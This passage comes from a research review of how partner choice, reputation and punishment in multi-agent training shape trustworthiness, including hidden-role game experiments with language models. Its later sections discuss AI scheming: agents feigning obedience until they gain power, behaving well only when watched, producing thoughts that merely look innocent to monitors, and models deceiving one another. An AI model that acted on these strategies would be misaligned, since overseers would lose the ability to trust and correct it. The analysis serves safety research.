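Training was unreliable. In Werewolf, a version of Mafia, the learner's win rate peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 during training. The clearest success was in Secret Hitler, where the win rate ended at about 0.63. Since the other players never changed, they can't have caused the instability by adapting. A win depends on the learner's guesses about the others, what it says, how everyone votes and luck, so the learner can tell very little from a single number at the end about which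 of these to improve.

Zhang and colleagues then had models read partial game transcripts instead of playing, and rewarded them for correctly inferring hidden roles. In Avalon, good and evil players vote on who goes on missions, which the evil players can sabotage. The model had to name each player's side. In Werewolf, it had to name the wolves. The table gives approximate accuracy early and late in training.

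| Model in Zhang and colleagues' study | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | unfinished | 0.29 to 0.38 |

The missing entry is a curve that Zhang and colleagues call a placeholder. In early runs with DeepSeek-7B, a change to the reward helped the model find evil players but made it worse at recognising good ones. A run with a simpler reward had not finished. A single accuracy figure hides this trade-off. Good players outnumber evil ones in Avalon, so some of the improvement there could also come from learning how many evil players to expect.

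Memorising the usual number of evil players probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a model that had only done that would not have gained most in the later stages, when it had the most evidence. Early in training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon fell as it saw more of the game, from about 0.58 after one mission to 0.48 after two and 0.41 after three. After training, the figures were 0.71, 0.85 and 0.80. Werewolf showed the same reversal over successive days. The comparison is imperfect because only games that are still undecided reach a third day or mission.

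Rewarding only the win did work for one role. Avalon's Assassin is an evil player who can still win after its side has lost the missions, by identifying which good player is Merlin. When Zhang and colleagues kept the learner in that role, its win rate climbed steadily, while learners in three other roles made much noisier progress. The Assassin's result depends heavily on one inference, so winning or losing is a good indication of whether that inference was right. After training, the Assassin often gave short, agreeable replies during the missions and saved its effort for the final guess.

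A model may judge the other players well and still fail to persuade them, so Zhang and colleagues also trained influence, for example by rewarding a player on the werewolf's side for drawing votes onto an innocent player of its choice. Qwen2.5-7B improved at this in all four repeated runs, by 7% to 26%. A separate experiment without training suggests that influence without good judgement can backfire. When Qwen3-4B was told to plan how to influence the others, its side's win rate in Werewolf fell from 21% to 12%. When it was also told to write down its beliefs about hidden roles, the win rate rose to 34%.

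Finally, the researchers trained one model to play every member of the good side in complete games, rewarding it for correct inferences and for moving the group in the intended direction. Win rates in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The model then played 100 games against each of nine other models, which played the wolves. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B.

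These win rates make the model's judgement look better than it was. Its score for identifying hidden roles in those matches was only between 0.52 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means finding every wolf and accusing nobody else. The model got no reward for winning itself, but it got extra reward for events such as exiling a wolf, which is most of what it takes to win. All the good players also ran the same network, and Sarkar's crewmates found their tricks under similar conditions. Good results against new wolves don't rule out such a trick here, because the good side was the same every time. Putting the trained model on a team with unfamiliar players would be a fairer test of its judgement.

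The trained model also scored higher when complete games were rated, with 2.52 out of 5 for overall value against 1.43 for the untrained one. Zhang and colleagues say they invited people to do the rating. But they also say they checked for overlap between their "scalable evaluator" and one of the opponent models, which suggests that a model supplied some of the scores.

### Judging by colour

An agent rewarded for correct judgements may still rely on the wrong evidence, such as a cue that happens to work in training. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a rowing game. Six players, some purple and some teal, pair up in boats to cross a river and collect apples. Two players who both paddle cross quickly. A player can also flail, which is slow but safe and makes a paddling partner lose points. Every player wears a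 badge that identifies it for the whole episode, so a learner can remember who paddled and look for that player before the next race.

Each learner trained among 20 bots whose networks no longer changed. The researchers had already trained half of these bots to prefer paddling and half to prefer flailing. Half of the 20 were purple and half were teal. Across communities, the researchers varied only how closely colour matched behaviour, from no correlation to a perfect one. They then tested each learner among unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

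Learners from strongly biased communities kept choosing partners by colour. The researchers measured this with an index that adds up how unevenly a learner shared boats with the two colours and subtracts how unevenly it shared them with paddlers and flailers. Scores range from −10 to 10 for a learner that picks partners at random, from 28 to 48 for one that chooses only by colour, and from −48 to −28 for one that chooses only by behaviour. The averages below include learners from every kind of community.

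| Learner in Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' study | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Memory and repeated races both helped agents choose by behaviour. But even the best learners, with eight races to watch the others, mostly ignored who was paddling, though they could see it. They chose by behaviour far less consistently than some agents chose by colour.

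The incentives explain much of this. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model in which an agent earns 3 per round with a cooperative partner and nothing if it cooperates with an uncooperative one. Over eight rounds in which colour is uninformative and half the partners cooperate, an agent that chooses by colour alone earns 12 on average. One that drops uncooperative partners earns 21, and one that also watches everybody else earns 22.5. But in a community where every purple partner cooperates, choosing purple earns the maximum of 24, and watching adds nothing. An agent trained there can therefore rely on colour without losing any earnings, but it will earn only about half of what it could once colour becomes uninformative.

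The trained learners' bias grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the link between colour and behaviour, although in theory an agent should exploit even a slight link to the full. Weakening a misleading cue should therefore help even when designers can't remove it. In an environment for language models, a partner's name or writing style might act as a similar cue if the dishonest partners all happened to come from one model. The learners in the boat race had no effect on the bots' behaviour, so the study does not show how partners would respond; an exploiter that could learn might, for example, try to change its colour to purple.

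### Prejudice and unfounded suspicion

A language model may already have such cues before it trains in these environments. Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover's *A closer look at how large language models 'trust' humans* (2026) compares more than 43,000 simulated decisions by models with those of about a thousand people. According to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), the decisions covered loans to owners of small businesses, donations to founders of charities, ratings of bosses and trust in babysitters.

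Models and people both favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning. People tended to form one overall impression, while the models treated competence, integrity and benevolence more like separate scores. Some models also lent or donated different amounts depending on the person's age or religion, and in certain cases gender, even when the descriptions were otherwise identical. Older people often received more, but sometimes less. Dover said the models' biases can be more systematic than people's, and sometimes stronger.

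The study measures models without training them, so it can't show whether training on accurate feedback would remove the bias. The boat race gives some reason for hope, since learners from unbiased communities showed no preference for a colour. But those learners had never acquired a preference, while a language model would have to unlearn its bias. Models also judged the same person differently, so an agent trained with one model as its judge could learn to display traits that another would rate lower.

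The models in Lerman and Dover's study were at least judging information they had in front of them. In AI Village, a project in which language models work together, each with its own computer and access to a shared group chat, one model saw evidence that didn't exist. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which twelve agents built a role-playing game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 had to sabotage the project that day. The agents could call meetings and vote a suspect out until the next day.

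GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others wary. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. DeepSeek searched a script GPT-5 had written and claimed that the pattern of blank spaces formed the word "EGG", the mark of sabotage in this game. The others all voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised, although it was not a saboteur on any day of the game.

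DeepSeek's discovery should not have changed anyone's judgement about the cheat and the unskilled partner. Evidence counts against a suspect only if it is more likely to turn up when the suspect is guilty, and somebody who searches blank spaces for long enough can find a pattern in anyone's script. The unanimous vote added little, since the other agents had apparently not reached their conclusions independently. Similarly, those of Sarkar's crewmates that had not witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter.

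Tekofsky also saw agents mistake incompetence for sabotage. Some of the older models made clumsy errors, such as inventing the result of a die roll or botching a code review, which more capable agents found suspicious. This was a single informal game with no training, so it can't show how often such misjudgments happen. The agents also had little chance to learn to judge better, because the rules penalized a false accuser only with the loss of a colleague for the day.

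## Partner choice and reputation as sources of pressure to be trustworthy

GPT-5 lost a day's work to a false accusation in the AI Village game, but it wasn't in training, so the vote didn't change its weights. If an agent is being trained and its reward depends on what others think of it, their judgements shape its behaviour. The simplest way to arrange this is to let agents choose their partners. Agents that make a good impression get more partnerships and earn more reward, and training then makes them more likely to repeat whatever made the impression.

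Whether this favours trustworthy conduct depends on how well the judges discriminate. Suppose that they choose a trustworthy agent with probability h and a cheat with probability f. A partnership is worth V to the agent they choose, and cheating adds g. A trustworthy agent expects hV and a cheat expects f(V + g), so trustworthiness pays when

hV > f(V + g).

Suppose, for illustration, that being chosen is worth V = 10, cheating adds g = 5, and judges choose trustworthy agents with probability h = 0.9. A trustworthy agent then expects 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the judges choose cheats 40% of the time, a cheat expects 0.4 × 15 = 6 and would do better by being honest. If they choose cheats 70% of the time, a cheat expects 10.5, and training will push honest agents towards cheating, even though the judges are still better than chance at telling the two apart. Honesty and cheating have the same expected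 value at f = 0.6, so training favours honesty only if the judges choose cheats less than 60% of the time.

Honesty earns more than cheating only if the ratio of f to h is below V/(V + g), which is two-thirds in this example. A judge that becomes warier of everyone and halves both probabilities reduces what every agent earns but doesn't change which conduct earns more. With random pairing, f equals h, so cheating earns more whenever g is above zero. The same is true if judges choose by a cue unrelated to conduct, such as colour.

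Judges that always notice cheating can apply more pressure. Suppose a partnership continues for another round with probability d, and an agent permanently drops any partner that cheats once. If an honest round is worth V and cheating adds g, an honest agent expects V/(1 − d) in total, while a cheat gets V + g once. With V = 10 and g = 5, honesty is the better choice if d is above one-third. But if cheating in one round would add 30, d has to be above three-quarters. An agent with a spotless record may therefore still cheat when the gain is large or the relationship is about to end.

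A learning agent has to discover this by trying both good and bad behaviour, not by calculation. Its learning algorithm has to connect a partnership today with good behaviour some time ago.

### Assortment

Evolutionary biologists have a similar problem explaining altruism, because a trait that helps others but harms its carrier ought to die out. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* that the basic requirement is assortment, which means that cooperators receive help from each other more often than chance predicts.

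They use a game in which groups of N players share a common pot. Each cooperator pays c to add b to the pot, which the whole group then divides equally, while defectors add nothing. Inside any one group, defectors come out ahead because they get the same share without paying. Across the whole population, the result can be different. Let e_C be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's partners, and e_D the average number among a defector's. Cooperators earn more on average when

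e_C − e_D > cN/b − 1.

For example, in groups of four with c = 1 and b = 2, a cooperator gets back half of its own contribution. The right-hand side is 1, so cooperators do better than defectors only if they have, on average, over one more cooperator among their three partners than defectors have. In randomly formed groups the two averages are equal, so cooperators do worse. If cooperators only meet each other, the difference is three, and each cooperator earns 1 while defectors earn nothing.

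Fletcher and Doebeli stress that this condition doesn't specify what produces the assortment, and they regard finding the mechanism as the real problem. Partner choice produces assortment by changing who meets whom. Reputation can produce it even when agents meet at random, if agents help only those with a good record. Cooperators then meet the same partners as defectors but get more help from them. That is enough because the condition depends on the help an agent receives, not on its partners' characters.

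Costly signals can also produce assortment, because judges can use them to choose partners. *Runaway Competition* models helping as such a signal. Each individual can give only limited help, so others compete to receive it, and they can make themselves more valuable as partners by being helpful.

A signal separates honest agents from cheats only if cheats must give up more to send it. Suppose, with the numbers above, that a signal raises the chance of getting a partnership from 0.4 to 0.9. This is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to an honest agent but 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 to a cheat, which gains more from each partnership. If both must give up the same amount to send the signal, the cheat will send it whenever the honest agent does. A record of good conduct can avoid this problem, because a cheat gives up g = 5 each time it behaves well, while an honest agent would have behaved well anyway. But the record has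 to be long enough, because if behaving well once were sufficient, a cheat would give up 5 to gain 7.5.

### Partner selection among learning agents

In the rowing game, learners chose partners among bots whose networks no longer changed. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained every agent, so the experiment tests how partner choice affects the agents being chosen.

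The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. At the start of every round, each agent picks a partner. The partner cannot refuse, and several agents may pick the same one. Each agent can see what every other agent did in its last game, but not in earlier ones. Agents get no reward for picking a partner, and their reward doesn't depend on other agents' points.

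Each agent has one network for picking partners and another for playing, both trained with Q-learning. In Q-learning, an agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, corrects the estimates as it plays, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. To experiment, it acts at random 5% of the time when playing and 10% of the time when picking. When playing, it sees only its partner's last move, so it has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite.

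Over 14 runs, learning went through four phases. All the agents soon learned to defect, because they hadn't yet learned to pick partners, so cooperating brought no extra games. By about episode 2,500, they had learned to find partners that had just cooperated, and they exploited them. At around episode 5,000, exploitation began to fall as agents learned to retaliate. Tit-for-tat spread, and mutual cooperation became the most common outcome by episode 10,000. After about 15,000 episodes, the population had mostly settled, and a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

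By episode 10,000, 90% of the partners that agents picked had cooperated in their previous game. This figure measures how well agents chose partners rather than the cooperation rate, since a partner that cooperated in one game may defect in the next.

The second phase shows that partner choice alone can fail to reward good behaviour. Cooperators got by far the most invitations but earned about as much as everybody else, because many of the agents that picked them then defected. In the terms of the condition above, h was high but V was low. Being popular began to raise an agent's earnings only when the agents doing the picking also behaved well, which they learned to do because of retaliation.

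In this environment, an agent that retaliates against a cheat by defecting has a defection on its record, so others avoid it in the next round as if it were a cheat. Agents that always cooperated did not have this problem, and they earned the most in the third phase, although they depended on tit-for-tat players to keep the cheats in check. A longer record, or one that showed whom an agent had defected against, could keep others from avoiding retaliators.

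The short record is also easy to exploit. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that an agent could cooperate occasionally to attract partners and then exploit them, a possibility the earlier experiment did not explore. Under the previous section's costly-signal calculation, an agent that plans to cheat may well gain by cooperating once first.

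When the program paired agents at random, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. Cooperation also failed when agents experimented too little, even over twice as many episodes, because they were slow to adjust their strategies. When agents experimented too much, the population went through the phases sooner but was less cooperative at the end, because random defections hurt cooperators. All the agents were equally able, so these experiments show that partner choice can put pressure on conduct, but not whether it would also make agents more competent.

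### Reputation when agents can't choose

The same three researchers and Julian García followed this up with a study of reputation, *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos et al., 2021). The study pairs agents at random, so a good reputation can bring an agent better treatment but not more games.

In each game, an agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner a benefit b. Every agent has a public reputation of 0 or 1, and a social norm determines how its actions change that reputation. The main experiments use a norm called stern judging, which gives an agent a good reputation if it cooperates with a partner who has a good reputation or defects against one who has a bad reputation. An agent that cooperates with everybody therefore loses its good reputation whenever it helps a partner with a bad one.

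Earlier models, in which agents copy successful strategies, predict about 70 to 75% cooperation among ten agents when b is 5. Ten Q-learners cooperated far less. With b at 5, stern judging worked hardly any better than a norm that gave everyone a bad reputation whatever they did. Even with b at 10, cooperation reached only about 40%.

The reason is that mutual defection is still an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. If everyone else defects regardless of reputation, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gains nothing from its good reputation. Cooperation is also an equilibrium, but agents can reach it only if enough of them start using reputations at about the same time. Early in training, agents behave erratically, so their reputations are poor predictors of what they will do next. Each agent also learns as though the others' strategies were fixed,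 which makes defection look like the better choice.

Agents also have to agree on what the labels mean, because the environment doesn't define 1 as good. A population can cooperate just as well by helping only agents labelled 0, but not if its members are divided between the two conventions.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, some agents in the population followed a fixed rule: always cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. The second was an "introspective" reward, which mixes an agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get by playing against itself. A defector does badly against a copy of itself, so this reward makes defection less attractive. The table gives the results for b = 5.

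| Who assigns reputations in Anastassacos and colleagues' 2021 study | Remedy | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The program, by stern judging | None | Little better than with meaningless reputations |
| The program, by stern judging | 20% fixed agents | Reliable cooperation |
| The program, by stern judging | Introspective reward | Up to 75% |
| The program, by stern judging | 5% fixed agents and introspective reward | At least 90% |
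| The agents themselves | None | Collapses into defection |
| The agents themselves | 50% fixed agents | 30% among the learners |
| The agents themselves | 50% fixed agents and introspective reward | 80% |

The fixed agents made a good reputation valuable from the start and established what the labels meant. The learners adopted the fixed agents' strategy. The introspective reward encouraged cooperation, but agents still disagreed about what the labels meant, so combining it with fixed agents worked better than using either alone.

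The last three rows come closest to agents judging one another. After each game, a randomly chosen agent rates both players and gets no reward for accuracy. Its only incentive to rate carefully is that careless ratings make reputations less useful to everyone, including itself, and that incentive was far too weak. Even with both remedies, the agents usually settled on a simpler norm than stern judging. They rated cooperation as good and defection as bad, whoever the partner was. Designers who want agents to produce useful reputations should probably reward them for accuracy, as Sarkar and colleagues did with the crewmates' votes in *Among Us*.

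In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), pairs of learners each chose whether to put four coins into a pot, which the program multiplied by a varying factor and split equally between them. At a factor of 3.5, contributing is each player's best choice. At 1.5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players end with 6 coins if both contribute and 4 if neither does, but if only one contributes, that player ends with 3 and the other with 7. Below 1, the pot shrinks and nobody should contribute. Each agent saw the factor with random error, so it could not be sure which game it was playing. This uncertainty substantially reduced cooperation, even in games where contributing was the best choice, and reputation and introspective rewards restored some of it.

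The reputation rule in this study depends on the true factor, but agents have to act on the factor they observe, so the rule can penalise an agent for a misreading as if it had been greedy. For example, an agent that misreads a factor of 1.5 as 0.9 and keeps its coins will lose its good reputation if its partner is in good standing, even though its decision was sensible given what it observed.

### Trust without identities

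*In Trust We Survive* studies agents that have neither partner choice nor reputation. Its method, Emergent Trust Learning, changes how an agent reacts to its recent outcomes. One test puts four agents on the floors of a tower and lowers a platform with four units of food past them. Each agent may eat up to two units, so greedy agents on the top floors can starve those below. The program reshuffles the agents among the floors after every round.

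Agents with the trust mechanism kept their success rate above 90% throughout, while ordinary Q-learners never achieved stable cooperation. The rate was high from the beginning, which suggests that the built-in reactions accounted for much of the success. Learning also contributed. After the researchers forced all the agents to be greedy for 200 episodes, the success rate started near zero and took about 3,000 episodes to climb back above 90%.

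The paper states that its form of trust "influences learning dynamics rather than partner choice". In the tower, agents can't tell who left them food or who took it, so they can't reward a moderate agent in particular. Any food it leaves benefits whoever is below it, including greedy agents. The experiment shows that a suitable reaction to good and bad outcomes can keep a group cooperative, but it puts no pressure on an individual to earn other agents' trust.

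### Punishment

A judge can also make cheating less profitable by fining the cheat. A fine of p, imposed with probability q, reduces the expected gain from cheating from g to g − qp. In the example above where judges chose cheats 70% of the time, a fine of 3 would make trustworthiness more profitable than cheating if judges imposed it for more than about 71% of offences.

The difficulty is that somebody has to impose the fine. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment, in which players can punish their own partners, with third-party punishment by uninvolved agents. They tested each kind alone and both together, with and without partner selection. In each experiment, which they repeated 20 times, five agents trained for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. With partner selection, each agent chose a partner for a whole episode based on public reputations. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation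 by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1, while punishing a defector raised it by 2 and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. Under one reward scheme, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. Every population with this scheme stopped punishing and ended in defection. Punishers did not make up the loss through a better reputation and the partners it attracts, although Dasgupta and Musolesi had expected that they might. Under the other scheme, an agent that punished a defector got 12 points back, for a net gain of 2, and all the populations learned to cooperate.

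Under the first scheme, agents that could choose partners by reputation still ended up defecting. This is in tension with the 2019 result, and partner choice evidently doesn't always produce cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi didn't test partner selection without punishment, so their study doesn't repeat the 2019 experiment exactly. Their agents also chose partners once every ten rounds instead of every round, and trained for far fewer episodes. At 2,500 episodes, the 2019 agents were only beginning to seek out cooperators and exploit them. But Dasgupta and Musolesi report that their populations settled within 2,000 episodes, so the shorter training may not explain the different result.

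When punishing was profitable, the kinds of punishment had different strengths:

- Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, but agents never stopped punishing cooperators as well, which was expensive.
- Both kinds together produced cooperation fastest and to the highest level. They also produced the lowest total reward, because every game gave agents two chances to punish wrongly.
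- Direct punishment with partner selection produced the highest total reward. Partner selection raised cooperation slightly and smoothed out cycles in which agents cheated and then faced punishment.

With direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators for about the first 140 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishing defectors earned them reward, and cooperation rose quickly from around episode 350. As defectors became rare, agents had fewer chances to earn reward by punishing and nearly stopped, though about a tenth of the population still defected. This resembles the judge that stops checking once its partner is right 95% of the time, because in both cases the pressure fades before the bad behaviour is gone.

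Reputation helped agents choose partners but was harmful when they used it to decide whom to punish. When agents could see reputations while deciding on punishment, populations drifted into defection. Dasgupta and Musolesi infer that punishment works better when it is based on what an agent has just done than on its past record. An agent that will be punished for its record however it behaves now has little reason to improve.

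Both sides learn in these experiments, but the judging is easy because the program determines which punishments count as just, and every agent sees complete and accurate reputations.

### Language models with reputations

Experiments with language models have mostly examined how information about others affects cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies public gossip in a game where agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help another agent that can never return the help. The program keeps changing the pairs, so a selfish agent's only reason to help is that others will hear about it and treat it better. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) instructs agents to rate each other, decide whether to gossip and choose a listener. This choice differs from choosing a partner, though gossip could make either choice better informed.

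*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that measures models without training them, found that reputation sustained cooperation much less well than repeated games with the same partner. Giving models richer information about a partner's past made reputation slightly less effective. Models playing with reputations often cited uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies as a reason for their choices, and never cited reciprocity.

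In *CoopEval*'s most troubling result, models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. If that pattern held in a training environment, a judged agent would do better by taking a new name than by building a good record. Training would then teach agents to discard their names if the environment allowed it.

Models that cooperate under a reputation system may do so for reasons that have little to do with reputation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game that economists and biologists use to study collective action on climate change. When scripted partners made every contribution a loss, the best reply was to contribute nothing, but every model contributed something. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled. The tests measured the models' existing habits, without further training. A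 model with such habits will cooperate with or without a reputation system, so researchers have to test the same models both ways before attributing cooperation to reputation.

Training might weaken those habits, since a model that contributes more than it gets back earns less reward. The model would then respond more to partner choice and reputation, but it would also be more likely to cheat wherever the judges are too inaccurate for honesty to earn more reward than cheating.

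## Whether the pressure produces trustworthy agents or convincing ones

An agent that behaves well only when watched attracts as many partners as one that behaves well all the time, and it also keeps whatever it gains by cheating unobserved. Partner choice therefore seems to favour convincing agents over trustworthy ones. The main reason to doubt this is that people have long chosen one another as partners, and many are honest even when nobody could find out.

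### The argument from human evolution

According to the hopeful argument, early humans depended on neighbours about as clever as themselves, who watched, remembered and talked about what they did. Anyone with a bad record lost partners. Somebody could avoid this by cheating only when it was safe, but that took constant calculation, and a mistake in front of equally clever neighbours could drive partners away. People who didn't want to cheat made no such mistakes, so evolution favoured sincere motives such as guilt and loyalty. Agents that train under similar conditions might acquire similar motives.

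The economist Robert Frank gave a version of this argument in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Someone who would feel guilty about breaking a promise keeps it even when they would gain by breaking it, so they lose out on that occasion. But if others can recognise such a person, they will offer them opportunities that they would not offer to a calculating one. This works only if the emotion has a visible sign that is hard to fake, such as blushing. In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber explain fairness through partner choice. Someone who takes too much loses partners to people who offer more, so people do best by sharing the burdens and benefits of cooperation impartially. On this account, the sense of fairness is sincere even though it evolved because it was useful.

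An example with invented numbers shows when a sincere agent, which never cheats, does better than a calculating one, which cheats whenever it thinks nobody is watching. Suppose that nobody is watching in 20% of rounds, and that cheating in such a round gains 5 points. The calculating agent then gains an average of 1 point per round by cheating. But suppose it mistakes a watched round for an unwatched one with probability x, and each mistake loses it partnerships worth 40 points. It then loses an average of 0.8 × 40x = 32x points per round, so the sincere agent does better only if x is above about 3%. Early humans probably made such mistakes often, because their neighbours were as clever as they were. An agent that can easily tell when its judges are watching would do better by calculating.

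Richard Ngo applied evolutionary reasoning to AI in the series *Shaping safer goals*. Building on Fletcher and Doebeli's work on assortment, he listed ways human cooperators came to interact with each other: recognising kin, observing others' intentions or past behaviour, sending costly signals, passing on what they had seen, and choosing different partners for different activities. He then asked what would have made people more altruistic. Cooperation would have been easier and more rewarding if people could have observed each other's brains directly. People would probably feel more broadly altruistic today if they had often cooperated with many other species. A designer of training environments could create these conditions for AI agents.

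Ngo called these examples intuition pumps and did not consider such changes robust enough to be a plausible path to safe AI. He expected it to be much easier to teach cooperation by making each agent's reward depend on the rewards of others, as Baker did. Even then, agents might learn to care about acquiring resources, because resources help an agent benefit others as well as itself. They would also earn reward by outcompeting each other unless the environment is purely cooperative.

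Ngo preferred to separate planning from working. In his proposal, a planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker earns the same reward but never sees the instructions, only the planner's short commands and feedback. The instructions change even within an episode, so the worker has to keep listening. It also works with many planners so that it doesn't just learn the habits of one. Since the reward depends on the task, the worker gains nothing by merely impressing the planner. Ngo hoped that workers trained this way would want only to do what the planner wants.

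The two agents' relative abilities also matter. A worker that is cleverer than its planner and sees everything the planner sees will sometimes get more reward by overriding it, whereas a worker that can't see most of the environment usually does better by obeying. Ngo also suggested environments in which agents learn most of what they know from other agents, and tasks that need large-scale coordination. In those tasks, one agent's disobedience harms the others, so they might learn to detect and punish it.

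Human evolution also gives grounds for pessimism. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that evolution plausibly also selected for vengefulness, selfishness, deception and spite towards outsiders. Competitive training could select for the same traits, especially if it rewards agents for outperforming each other, because one agent's loss is then another's gain. Partner choice may have made people trustworthy enough to live together, but few would trust a randomly chosen person with the codes to a nuclear arsenal.

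### Different motives behind the same conduct

Training can affect an agent's motives only through the behaviour they produce. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that we should therefore expect AI systems to have motives that cause the behaviour training selects for. Many motives can do this. An agent might behave well because it wants reward for its own sake, or because behaving well now helps it pursue an unrelated long-term goal later. An agent that cares about its partners would behave equally well in training, so training would not favour it over the others.

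Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that if an AI system could come to seek reward, it could equally come to seek something close to reward. In an environment where agents choose their partners, other agents' approval is an obvious candidate. An agent with this motive might behave very well among discerning judges and flatter gullible ones.

A single kind of behaviour can reveal little about an agent's preferences. The 2025 paper *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes two fine-tuned models, one trained on choices that maximise its own payoff and the other on choices that also give weight to morality. Both proposed equal splits in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. A selfish player has good reason to offer an equal split if it expects the other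 player to reject a low offer, so a judge that saw only the proposals could not tell the models apart.

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo described how an agent might learn to exploit this ambiguity. Suppose that long training has taught an agent to amass resources, and its developers then train it to run a company without hoarding resources for itself. It could lose the old goal, or it could realise that it would best achieve that goal by feigning obedience until it has more power. In both cases it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thought feigned obedience more likely, because it requires only one extra inference, while losing the goal means undoing something that training had repeatedly reinforced.

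Ngo proposed having humans instruct agents directly during the long first phase of training, with large rewards for obedience. Commenters on the post objected that agents could learn to obey for the wrong reasons. One suggested that training might select agents that want to live and know they will die if they disobey, and that these agents would no longer be afraid once they left the simulation. Another argued that an agent that already valued its own survival could learn that following instructions helps it survive.

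Ngo agreed that this was a concern but saw two differences from the example of the chief executive. Training in obedience could begin perhaps 20% of the way through instead of 99%, before other motives were so firmly established. The instructions could also be designed to conflict with the agent's motives, so that following those motives would no longer earn reward. The same remedies could apply to training for honesty, for instance by often putting agents in situations where they lose resources or allies by being honest. They are harder to apply to language models, which learn a great deal about honesty and deception from human text before they interact with other agents.

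*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* is more pessimistic. It argues that almost every reward function in the literature would eventually lead to AI that pretends to be cooperative while secretly looking for opportunities to do great harm. One reason is that a penalty for lying applies only to detected lies. The post mainly concerns brain-like AI, and applies the argument to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. If the argument is right, more training in the environments described here would make the problem worse.

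Most people get nervous when they lie and find it hard to act normally, which gives others some protection against this sort of pretence. AI systems have no obvious reason to show the same signs, and their developers train them to imitate human language and win people's approval. A sincere manner is therefore weaker evidence of honesty in an AI system than in a person.

On the other hand, people can record everything an AI system does and inspect some of the computation behind it, which they can't do with each other. Judges in a training environment could have similar access. If that access reduced the safe rounds in the example above from 20% to 5%, sincerity would be the better strategy once x was above about 0.7%. But researchers can interpret only part of what a network computes, and a deceptive plan might be in the rest. Once the judge's reading of an agent's thoughts affects the agent's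 reward, training also favours thoughts that merely look innocent. And if researchers could recognise honest thinking reliably, they could reward it directly and would have less need for agents to judge one another.

Agents can also do well among other agents by means other than honesty. Ngo expected gathering resources and building coalitions to become core motives because they are useful in almost any multi-agent environment. The two agents that kept a third from the food in Baker's *Oasis* were reliable allies to each other. Where agents vote on whom to trust, one might create many simple agents that always vote its way. Designers can reduce the pressure to use such strategies by providing plenty of resources and rewarding cooperation generously, but agents trained under these conditions may behave differently when resources are scarce.

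### What competition did to language models

Some experiments have trained language models under competitive pressure and measured the effect on their honesty. These experiments need a baseline, because models sometimes deceive each other without that training. *Four Bridges* (2026) cites reports of models deceiving without being told to, in settings including long simulations, conversations with conflicting incentives and a hidden-role game.

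El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the messages that the majority preferred. The other also taught it to predict the reasons audience members gave. El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for falsehoods in messages about 1,024 new items per task, and checked its accuracy against human ratings.

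| Model in El and Zou's study | Type of falsehood | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Also trained on audience's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
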